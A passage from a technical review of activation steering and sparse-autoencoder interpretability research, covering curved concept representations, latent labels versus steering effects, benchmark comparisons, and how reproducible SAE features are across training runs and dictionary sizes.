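where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. The vector to add is (R − I)x, which depends on the activation, so it differs from day to day. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* proposes steering of this kind, in which the added vector is a linear function of the current activation. In toy classification problems, it did better than a fixed vector when steering required a complicated change, but it needed more data when the change was simple.

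### Steering along a curve

If activations for a concept lie on a curve, a straight path between two of them leaves the curve. On the circle of days of the week, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday is 0.22 of the radius from the center, where no day stands out. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared steering along the curve with steering in a straight line in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each day, fitted a smooth curve through the averages, and steered from one day to another by each path. They did the same for months, letters and ages.

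Along the curve, the most likely answer moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. On the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't neighbors, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the model's predictions strayed from those it makes without steering. On average, they strayed about 2.8 times as far along the straight paths as along the curved ones.

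*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar problem with numbers. Its experiment used a difference-in-means vector to steer a model's predictions from a normal distribution centered on 300 toward one centered on 700. By the time the center reached 500, the predictions had spread out much too widely. Steering along a curve in activation space kept the spread about right.

Both paths in the comparison by Wurgaft and colleagues end at the same activation, though, so someone who only wants the model to say "Thursday" gains nothing from the curved path. The curved path is useful for reaching intermediate values, but it isn't clear that days of the week have any.

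*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether models represent times between one day of the week and the next. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts Mistral's activation toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifts it toward Tuesday, which suggests a continuous scale of time. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was never more than 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size. Steering partway toward the next day hardly changed the hour at which the model predicted a train would leave, but steering along a direction outside the circle of days changed it by one to two hours.

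When they steered around the circle at an early layer, the output barely changed near each day and then changed quickly on the way to the next. The change was smoother at the layer that Wurgaft and colleagues used, which is close to the output. In tens of thousands of web page excerpts, the activations clustered around the seven days, with none in between.

Gupta and colleagues therefore describe the representation as seven spokes. Prompts that express uncertainty about the day mostly move the activation along a spoke rather than between spokes. This resembles Olah's remark that the Monday vector gets shorter when the reference to Monday is ambiguous. Seven vectors whose lengths reflect confidence fit the linear representation hypothesis much better than a continuous ring does, and an SAE could give each its own decoder column. These columns would still not help to move the day forward by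 one when the starting day is unknown.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) also finds fixed vectors unreliable, but it still represents each change of concept as a straight axis rather than a curve. It attributes the uneven effects of steering to the part of the vector perpendicular to that axis, which can point into a sensitive or an insensitive region.

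### What each encoder can recover

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that each SAE can recover only concepts arranged in the way its encoder assumes. An SAE may therefore be unable to find some concepts, even if the model has a separate region of activation space for every concept.

The inputs that activate a ReLU latent lie on one side of a flat boundary, because the latent only compares one dot product with a fixed value. The latent can therefore match a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all others. If three concepts lie along one direction at lengths 1, 2 and 3, any boundary that puts the middle concept on the active side also puts at least one of the others there, so no ReLU latent can be active for the middle concept alone. JumpReLU has the same limitation, because its threshold also gives a flat boundary. These latents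 would have the same problem with a model that used one direction at four lengths for four tasks.

Hindupur and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on clusters of points in two dimensions, where each cluster stood for a concept. Clusters far from the center were easy to separate from the others with a straight line, but those near it weren't. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 if a latent is active on every example of its concept and on nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a separable concept but never more than 0.5 on one that wasn't. A latent active on every point in three clusters of the same size would also score 0.5.

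TopK makes a different assumption, since it keeps only the k most active latents for each input. This lets it separate concepts that differ in angle, but it gives a concept with 6 dimensions as many active latents as one with 126. In a second test, it reconstructed a concept well only when k was larger than the number of dimensions the concept needed. Hindupur and colleagues also designed SpaDE, an SAE whose latents respond to an input's distance from learned points. It scored 1 on both the separable concept and the inseparable one. They don't present SpaDE as the best choice in general, because it assumes that distance separates concepts, and they tested only concepts that never occur together.

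These experiments mostly used artificial data and small models. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of SAE on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and examined how they represented curved concepts such as years, colors and temperatures. An SAE could represent such a concept with a few columns that span the space containing the curve. The three columns 120 degrees apart in the earlier example can rebuild any point on a circle with at most two of them active. But SAE training rewards sparsity, and seven columns, one for each day, would need only one active latent per day.

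All five kinds spread each curve over many latents, most of which covered only a stretch of it. On the curve for years, some latents were active only for years ending in a particular digit, and others tracked the decade. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with a single latent is often brittle because its decoder column describes one stretch of a curve, so adding more of it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it.

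They propose treating groups of latents as the unit, but the groups are hard to find. Engels and colleagues had grouped columns by the cosines between them. Bhalla and colleagues found that this failed to separate days, colors and temperatures, and that grouping by statistics on which latents are active together worked much better. They also found a curve nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They call such grouping a workaround until someone builds an SAE designed to find curves directly.

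### All concepts or some

Defenders of linearity can reply that a circle is still linear in a broader sense. Every point on it is a sum of two fixed directions:

cos θ · e₁ + sin θ · e₂

Engels and colleagues added a note saying that their circles lie in a linear subspace that isn't one-dimensional. Olah has also argued that representing concepts as directions matters more than each concept needing only one direction. In this broader form of linearity, z = Ac can describe days of the week if A has two columns for them. However, the two multipliers, cos θ and sin θ, can't vary independently because their squares always sum to 1. Raising one and leaving the other alone produces a point that represents no day. The claim that the model represents concepts in linear subspaces can therefore be true even if the claim that adding one column changes one concept is false. Onion representations don't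 fit even the broader form, because all the positions share the same directions.

A second reply is that a few counterexamples don't make linearity useless. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith distinguishes the strong hypothesis that models represent all concepts linearly from the weak hypothesis that they represent some concepts linearly. The small GRUs are a counterexample to the strong hypothesis as a claim about neural networks in general. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but denies that this happens reliably enough to assume it for the next concept.

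The weak hypothesis has a good practical record. For example, *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) studied why chat models add disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". In three models, adding a single direction produced more disclaimers and removing it produced fewer, while a random direction of the same size had little effect. Steering along a fixed direction can also be refined. Wang and colleagues improved on GPT-6 Astra's edit by training a second vector to set how far to push activations along the fixed direction.

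Successes like these don't refute Hewitt's argument, because each concerns one concept at the strengths tested. But researchers can estimate in advance whether a fixed vector will work for a concept. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering works better when activations with and without the behavior are well separated, and that it is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behavior. Anyone with labeled examples can check for both conditions before steering, but the label on a decoder column doesn't show whether either holds.

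## Does a latent's label predict what its column does?

A label describes the texts that activate a latent, but the effect of steering with the latent's decoder column depends on how later layers process it. So a label can describe those texts accurately and still predict the effect of steering poorly.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that data on when latents are active can't, in general, determine what happens when someone changes them. For example, suppose two latents always have the same value in ordinary text, but later layers use only the second. The first predicts the model's output as well as the second does, so anyone who studied only ordinary text would credit it with the effect, even though adding its column would not change the output.

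Labels can also be wrong about what activates a latent. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that Neuronpedia labels as third-person singular verbs. Texts written to fit that label didn't activate it, but the word "Hates" in film titles did.

### Detecting a word and writing it

Arad and colleagues measured separately how closely a latent is tied to its input and how strongly it affects the output. Both measures start from the tokens that the latent's column favors. The logit lens scores every token by multiplying the column by the model's output matrix, as if the column had already reached the last layer. L is the set of 20 tokens with the highest scores.

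For the input score, they took up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the latent and noted the token in each sentence where its value was highest. If T is the set of those tokens, the input score is the share of them that are also in L:

S_in = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ L}| / |T|

For the output score, they gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and strongly amplified the latent. They then found the token in L that ranked highest among the model's predictions. With p as its probability, r as its rank and |V| as the size of the vocabulary, the score is

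P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in parentheses is close to 1 for any plausible next token. The output score is therefore roughly the model's probability for one of the tokens the latent's column promotes most, measured when the latent is amplified.

A latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. It is active on the word "primary", and its column favors "primary" too. But when Arad and colleagues steered with it strongly after the words "She saw a", the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". At a medium strength, the model wrote about a teacher, which they count as no effect. The label "primary" seems right about what the column represents. But the column carries information to later layers about which word the model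 has just read, so adding it doesn't make the model write "primary".

A latent in layer 22 has the opposite scores, 0 for input and 0.81 for output. Its column promotes "hair", and when steered with it at a suitable strength, the model continued the same opening with a girl in the crowd, "her hair a mess". None of the tokens that most activated this latent were among those its column most promotes, so a label based on the activating tokens could easily leave out hair.

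Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and in between, both scores were low. Few latents scored high on both, and steering with these often produced a word that commonly follows the labeled one. For example, a latent for "contact" filled the text with "lenses".

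Columns in the middle layers may still be useful despite their low scores. The output score is based on a fixed set of words, while a column for a villainous persona might change which words are likely in every context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) raises the more general possibility that a latent can contribute coherently to a model's output without pushing token scores in one shared direction.

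### How much does filtering help?

When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with output scores of at least 0.9, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 1.1 to 1.4 words from L, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 without the filter. Keeping random sets of the same size made no difference. The test is partly circular because the filter and the measure of success use the same list of words.

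AxBench is a more independent test because its judge checks the text against the latent's label. The table shows scores out of 2 for the instruction-following version of Gemma-2-9B. The rows marked AxBench are the benchmark's original results.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE columns (AxBench) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE columns, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
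| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 (AxBench) | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Arad and colleagues describe the overall improvement as two- to threefold, but their scores were already higher than AxBench's before filtering. Filtering raised the score by 86 percent at layer 20 but by only a fifth at layer 31, where about three quarters of the total gain came before filtering.

Arad and colleagues attribute the higher starting point to a different sample of instructions or to instability in their judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their way of averaging probably also contributed. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each answer, then averages over answers. Arad and colleagues average each rating over a concept's answers first, then take the harmonic mean. Suppose there are two fluent answers, one that is all about the concept but ignores the instruction, and one that follows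 the instruction but ignores the concept. AxBench gives both answers 0. Averaging first gives 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, for a score of 1.2. Averaging first can never give a lower score than AxBench's method, so the comparison between the filtered columns and ReFT-r1 is biased toward the columns.

When the filter removes a latent, it also removes that latent's concept from the average, because AxBench pairs each concept with only one latent. ReFT-r1's average still includes every concept. If the strictest filter at layer 20 kept half of the concepts and the rest counted as failures, the average would be 0.273, which is lower than with no filter. The filter is good at identifying columns that work, but it doesn't help someone steer toward a concept it discards.

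### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels instead. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, whose users had tagged their own questions with topics such as "baseball". The procedure had four steps:

1. For every post, compute the share of tokens on which each latent is active, and treat the latent as detecting a topic if the share passes a threshold.
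2. Use the F1 score to measure how well these detections match each tag.
3. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of tag and latent.

The F1 score was calibrated as if only one post in a thousand had the tag. This makes scores for rare and common tags comparable, and it heavily penalizes latents that are also active on other topics.

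For each pair, they tried 20 steering strengths on 20 ordinary instructions, using some of the instructions to choose the strength and the others to score it. In Gemma-2-9B, columns labeled from several of the forums steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA. They still scored below prompting overall, but most of the gap in the rating for expressing the concept closed. The remaining overall gap must come largely from fluency and following instructions, which fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of steering as controlled damage to the model.

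Some steered answers matched their column's label well. With a column labeled "alcohol", the model correctly translated "good evening" into French, then advised the user to drink responsibly. With one labeled "dinosaur", it suggested dinosaur-themed names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school. Other labels were close but not exact. The "equipment" column produced advice about shoes, and the "training" column produced the word "hypertrophy" repeatedly. The judge could also be too strict, as when it gave the "ornithology" column no credit for a biography in which Walt Disney starts life as a "mousey-looking bird".

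Leaving out the output score made little difference, so these latents steered well mainly because they detected a topic well. This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues' finding that what activates a latent is a poor predictor of how well it steers, but the two studies measured activity differently. The "primary" latent has a high input score because of a single word, while a latent that is active on a large share of a post about baseball must be tracking the subject. A topic usually continues into the next sentence, so it makes sense that a topic latent's column would affect what the model writes next.

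The latents that Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than random ones even with their original Neuronpedia labels, so choosing the right latents mattered as well as relabeling them. The method also worked at a layer they hadn't used to tune it, but they didn't manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the available SAEs.

They started with about 131,000 latents, kept the few that best matched some tag, and found that the labels of these latents usually predict what their columns do. Someone who wants less sycophancy starts instead with the concept and needs to know whether any latent matches it. The success of the "dinosaur" column doesn't help them if the latent nearest to sycophancy is active on compliments, or if no latent is close to it.

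### Steering grids

Most people who check a label by steering use one column at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, propose a grid that tests several additions to the activation, each at a range of positive and negative strengths. The additions are the column alone, several columns together, and a random direction that disturbs the activation equally.

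Researchers labeled one latent in Qwen3-1.7B "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on passages such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Without steering, 87.5 percent of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. Subtracting 1,000 units of the latent's decoder column lowered this to 3 percent, as the label predicts. But adding 500 units also lowered it, to 34 percent, and the model began to describe itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". They conclude that the label describes the conditions under which the latent is normally active, not how steering with its column changes the output.

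However, only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength were free of repeated phrases. In Gemma-2-2B, subtracting 200 units of a similar latent's column reduced disclaimers from 97 to 61 percent and raised the share of answers written mostly as "we" from 6 to 100 percent, with no loss of variety in the wording. The label predicts the fall in disclaimers, but it gives no reason to expect the side effect of switching to "we".

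The Qwen case is weaker evidence against labels than it first appears. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also asked Claude Opus 4.7 to label the latent from the texts that activated it most, without telling it about the steering. In both of two runs, Claude described introspective self-reflection and didn't mention disclaimers. That label predicts the contemplative voice rather well. The original label reflected a striking phrase in the texts rather than what they were about. It is unclear how common such cases are. A search through 50 Qwen latents found no others that held up, but the model's text was already breaking down at the steering strengths where a change of voice might have appeared.

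Steering with several columns together produced effects that no single label suggests. Subtracting 500 units of the disclaimer column, a column for philosophy of mind or a column for wonder on its own left Qwen's tomato soup recipe intact. Subtracting all three kept the recipe's layout but filled it with invented names and codes. Such text appeared in 7 of 72 answers to a mixed set of prompts, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that disturbed the activations about equally. Five other sets of three columns produced none in 360 answers. So the damage depended on which columns were subtracted, though none of the three labels relates to soup. In Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting a single column at a matching size did about as much harm as subtracting three, so part of the joint effect may come from the larger size of the combined subtraction.

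### Predicting steerability from geometry

A column's position among the other columns also helps predict how it will steer, and measuring it requires no label or test text. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) selected latents that were more active on harmful requests than on neutral text. For each latent, they looked for the smallest steering strength that raised the model's refusal rate on 100 requests by at least 10 percentage points. They compared this strength with the column's average cosine with its 50 nearest columns, a measure of how crowded its surroundings are.

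Columns in crowded regions tended to need less strength. In Gemma-2-9B, the rank correlation between crowding and the required strength was −0.55, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. It was −0.29 at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-8B, crowding didn't predict the order at all among columns that worked. Even in the Gemma models, crowding helped rank the columns but barely predicted how much strength each one needed. The study covers only refusal, and its keyword test caught just 57.5 percent of refusals, which probably makes the correlations look weaker than they are.

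Khan and colleagues explain the pattern by overlap. Adding a column also adds a little of every column with a similar direction, and if those neighbors promote refusal too, they strengthen the effect. A column can therefore be easy to steer with because it is not selective. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbors of columns that were easy to steer with were 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbors of difficult ones.

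*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measured these side effects directly. For 300 latents in each of four models, it added one unit of the latent's column to the model's activations, then recorded whether the effect on token scores pointed the same way in different contexts and how many latents in a later layer changed. In GPT-2 small, columns in crowded regions changed more of the later latents, with a rank correlation of 0.47. The crowding that made refusal easier to steer in Gemma is therefore associated with more side effects in GPT-2 small, although neither study measured both the strength needed and the side effects.

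The best predictor differed between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was how strongly a column directly affects token scores. Duan then combined several such measures to pick columns that should steer cleanly, and tested them on new text. In GPT-2 small, the chosen columns had more consistent effects and fewer side effects than columns predicted to be messy. In Llama, the chosen columns disturbed about a quarter fewer latents for the same size of effect, but their effects were no more consistent.

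In Duan's raw figures for Gemma-2-2B and Llama, a column's effect in one context had a cosine of only about 0.2 with its average effect over all contexts, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 in GPT-2 small. If adding one unit of a column does something different each time, no short label can describe its effect accurately. But one unit is a small push in these models, and larger pushes might have more consistent effects.

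### Selecting neighbors as well

Another approach steers with many columns at once, using labeled texts to select them. The usual method ranks latents by how differently they activate on texts with and without the wanted property, then combines the columns of the top k. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) found that this ranking is only a rough guide to which columns steer well. When they kept the top 50 latents and drew another 50 at random from those ranked between 50 and 150, some of the resulting sets steered better than the top 100.

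An SAE may often split a concept among several latents, some of which rank low even though their columns would help. One method therefore takes the highest-ranked latents as a core, adds the latents whose columns have the highest cosines with them, and weights each added column in proportion to its cosine. The additions helped fairly consistently, but the gains were small. On Llama-2-7B, they raised one selection method's success rate at making text less toxic from 80.8 to 85.3 percent. With the same selection method on Gemma-2-2B, the gain was 0.02 percentage points. On Gemma-3-12B, 11 of 12 comparisons improved, none by more than 3 points.

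Some of the latents selected for reducing toxicity have labels that seem unrelated to it. Of the five that ranked highest, two had labels about anger and sexual vulgarity, as expected, but the top one was labeled as creativity in arts and design and the third as medical test results. These last two may be mislabeled, or they may respond to some accidental difference between the toxic and harmless texts.

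Similar columns also did not have similar labels. A latent labeled as being about differing values in relationships had a cosine of 0.54 with one about women's health issues in the workplace, and 0.44 with one about programming errors. The pairs whose labels did match, such as anger and profanity, had cosines of only about 0.2, which is below the level that Liu and colleagues consider unlikely to arise by chance. If both the labels and the columns captured the model's concepts, we would expect the pairs with matching labels to have the higher cosines.

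### Reading a column's meaning from its label

A label is most trustworthy when its latent tracks a topic through whole passages and someone has checked it against independently labeled texts. Few labels in a public catalog meet that standard. For the rest, a label is a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist, and there is a cheap way to test the shortlist before steering with it. Guo and colleagues tested attribution, the estimate based on the slope of the output score, on four models and 11 tasks such as naming capitals and doing arithmetic. When they removed single latents, attribution correctly predicted whether the right answer would become more or less likely in 91 to 97 percent of cases. Predictions based on how the latent's activity varied with the output were right in 17 to 35 percent. (That is worse than a coin toss partly because those predictions were often zero, which counted as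 wrong.)

Attribution is reliable only for modest changes. When Guo and colleagues added a column in an amount equal to its latent's highest observed value, attribution usually predicted the sign of the effect correctly. At five times that amount, its estimate of the effect's size was badly off for most columns. Attribution also requires choosing an output to measure, such as the probability of "Turkish" after a sentence about Turkey, so it can't reveal an effect that nobody thought to look for. Steering grids have a similar limit. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured the change to "we" in Gemma's answers with a detector written for that purpose, and none of the general measures they tried picked up such changes.

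A misleading label does not refute the theory that columns are the model's own concept directions. Adding the "primary" column makes Gemma write "school", but the column could still be exactly the direction that Gemma uses to record that it has just read the word "primary".

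## Does training find the same columns twice?

SAE training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed, chosen independently of the language model. If decoder columns were the directions the model uses to represent concepts, training again with another seed should produce the same columns, and a larger dictionary should keep them while adding others. If the columns change from run to run, the direction someone steers with depends partly on the seed. Disagreement between runs means that at least some of the columns are wrong or incomplete, though agreement wouldn't prove that they are right.

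### Matching latents between runs

An SAE's latents come in arbitrary order, so comparing two SAEs means finding a counterpart for each latent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize the average cosine. They paired the latents once by decoder column and once by reading direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

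"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" reports that two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on one MLP of Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, shared only 42 percent of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were shared. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

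A cosine of 0.7 between two columns is far above chance, but it is a loose standard for steering. The columns are about 45 degrees apart, so adding one unit of the first adds 0.7 units along the second and about 0.7 units perpendicular to it.

The cosines clustered at high and low values with few in between, so most of the unpaired latents fell well short of a match. Some of them had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that label could tell which texts activated the latent about 87 percent of the time. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine of 0.10 with it and responded to short fragments inside longer words. Someone with only that other SAE would probably find no column for the abbreviated country names.

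Agreement was lower for SAEs with larger dictionaries or more active latents per token, and higher for SAEs trained longer. ReLU and gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss having many local optima (solutions that no small change improves), so where training ends depends on where it began. They regard an SAE's latents as a useful way of dividing up activation space, not as a list of the features the model uses.

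### Columns that split

A larger dictionary often replaces one latent with several narrower ones, as happened to the San Francisco latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) describes a GPT-2 latent for the word "talk". When the dictionary doubled from 24,576 latents to 49,152, the "talk" latent split into seven, including one for "talk" as a noun, one for "talk" at the start of a sentence and one for phrases such as "let's talk about".

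Steering with the second of these would probably encourage commands as well as talking. Steering toward talking in general would require finding the columns that cover parts of it and combining them, but adding more columns helps only up to a point. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of columns in their steering vectors from 100 to 1,500, success generally rose quickly and then leveled off or fell, as the vectors came to include columns with little effect or the wrong effect.

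Larger dictionaries also contain concepts that smaller ones miss. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information the smaller SAE lacked, and if it got worse, the smaller SAE already had that information. Latents whose columns had no close match in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. In one GPT-2 SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in an SAE half the size.

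### A general latent with gaps

Splitting is fairly easy to notice because the pieces have recognizable labels. In absorption, a general latent keeps its label but is inactive on some examples of its concept, where a more specific latent is active instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered this in *A is for Absorption* by asking Gemma-2-2B for the first letters of words. One GemmaScope latent was active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", which activated a latent for that word instead.

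The "short" latent's column had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for words starting with S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the latent was about five times as active on "short" as the main latent was on other words, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it hurt the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than ablating any other latent did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the part of its column along the probe's direction, ablating the latent made no significant difference.

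Absorption happens because it makes the code sparser. Suppose that 25 percent of tokens contain a general concept with direction a₁, and that a fifth of those also contain a specific concept with direction a₂, which never occurs alone. Both directions have length 1 and they are at right angles. The SAE can use either of these pairs of columns to rebuild every activation exactly:

| Columns | Average active latents | Average L1 norm |
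|---|---|---|
| a₁ and a₂ | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| a₁ and (a₁ + a₂)/√2 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

With the second pair, the general latent can stay inactive whenever the specific one is active. Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data with these frequencies, and it learned this solution. Absorption doesn't need a spare latent, unlike the merged column m in the earlier example. Comparing seeds might not reveal it either, since every run can lower its loss in the same way. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider or sparser SAEs.

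In the artificial example, the general column still represents only the general concept, so adding it works as intended. Adding the specific column raises both concepts. This may be harmless for "short", which starts with S, but it would matter to someone who wanted to raise only the specific concept.

Absorption does the most damage when the goal is to suppress a concept. Clamping the general latent to zero changes nothing on "short", because the latent is already inactive there. If a latent for deception had a similar gap, clamping it would fail to suppress one kind of deception, and the gap would not be apparent from the latent's label. Directional ablation would avoid the problem in this example because it doesn't use the encoder.

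### Taking a column apart

Training for sparsity can also favor columns that combine concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each color and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and represent a blue square with only one. The larger SAE then has a column for blue squares but none for blue alone, so steering toward blue with any one of its columns also adds a shape.

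Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder columns of the first. The meta-SAE rebuilds each column from about four of its own 2,304 columns. For example, it broke the column for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a column's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance.

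Bussmann and colleagues tried steering with whole columns and with their parts. For Tokyo, GPT-2 normally ranks Japan, Japanese, Asia and the yen above the French and Egyptian alternatives. When they clamped the Tokyo latent to zero and the Paris latent to its usual value, all four answers switched to those for Paris. When they swapped only some of the parts, the language and currency changed to French and the euro while the country and continent remained Japan and Asia, though some margins were small.

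The whole column works well for making the model treat Tokyo as Paris, but poorly for changing the language alone. The parts aren't clearly the model's basic concepts either. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55 percent of the variance in the columns, and some edits worked for odd reasons, as when a part for words ending in an "-us" sound moved Tokyo to France. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a model has basic units, and advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

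### Missing, or just cut differently?

A latent that fails to reappear may still correspond to something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent had a close match in the other runs, comparing only decoder columns. About 52 percent of latents reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in no more than 5 percent.

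The unstable latents were active less often and mattered less to the reconstruction. Their labels also tended to describe surface features of text. About 39 percent of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11 percent for stable latents. Few people would want to steer with a column for a string of letters, so instability may do less harm than the raw percentages suggest.

Together, the unstable columns occupied a region with fewer dimensions than the stable ones did, and that region was much the same in every run. This can happen if activations are spread evenly in all directions around a plane. Three columns 120 degrees apart then rebuild them equally well after any rotation, so each run can settle on a different angle. Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data in which 20 of 100 true directions shared a plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the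 time, while the other 80 nearly always did.

So an unstable column can point into the right region without matching any one concept there. Adding it would change a mixture of related concepts, and the mixture would differ between training runs.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that the variation is compatible with a single true set of concepts. In their theory, a small dictionary recovers the most common concepts and a larger one adds rarer ones. Even for someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day, separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient than a single word "sidewalktree", because describing a tree alone would then take a second word meaning "no sidewalk".

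The theory predicts that many latents will have matches in every larger SAE. In two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, about 70 percent of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches at all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 latents. General latents that had disappeared through splitting sometimes came back at the largest sizes. If a column has split, a much larger SAE might therefore work better than a smaller one.

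This is the best evidence that dictionaries converge on something, but Peng and colleagues didn't steer with the columns, and they used embedding models, which don't generate text. Their proof that the true dictionary is unique also assumes that every combination of up to a certain number of concepts occurs, at freely varying strengths. The colored shapes violate this assumption because no shape is both blue and red.

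### Random controls

An SAE can score well on standard tests without having found real concepts, and comparing SAEs trained with different seeds can reveal this. Heap et al. (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, recommend routine comparisons with randomized baselines. Gerasimov and colleagues made such a baseline by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Many of the SAEs' latents still got labels that predicted their activity well, but few of them reappeared across seeds.

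Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized the SAE instead. In one control, each decoder column started in a random direction and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that direction throughout training. These SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones on the accuracy of labels (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting a concept with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72). They scored 0.73 on editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak, and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72.

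This result is weaker evidence against decoder columns than it may seem, because a column can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept direction perpendicular to that starting point, far more than chance would give. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the columns completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6. The editing test also trains a filter that selects which latents to change, so many poor columns can succeed together. The test therefore doesn't establish that a single random column would steer as well as a learned one. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

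Their results on artificial data are more worrying for steering toward a rare concept. They built activations from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others, and gave each SAE a matching number of latents. TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions and three other designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them the most common ones. All four still explained about 71 percent of the variance in the activations.

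### Making training more repeatable

The choice of SAE has a large effect on stability. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
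| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |

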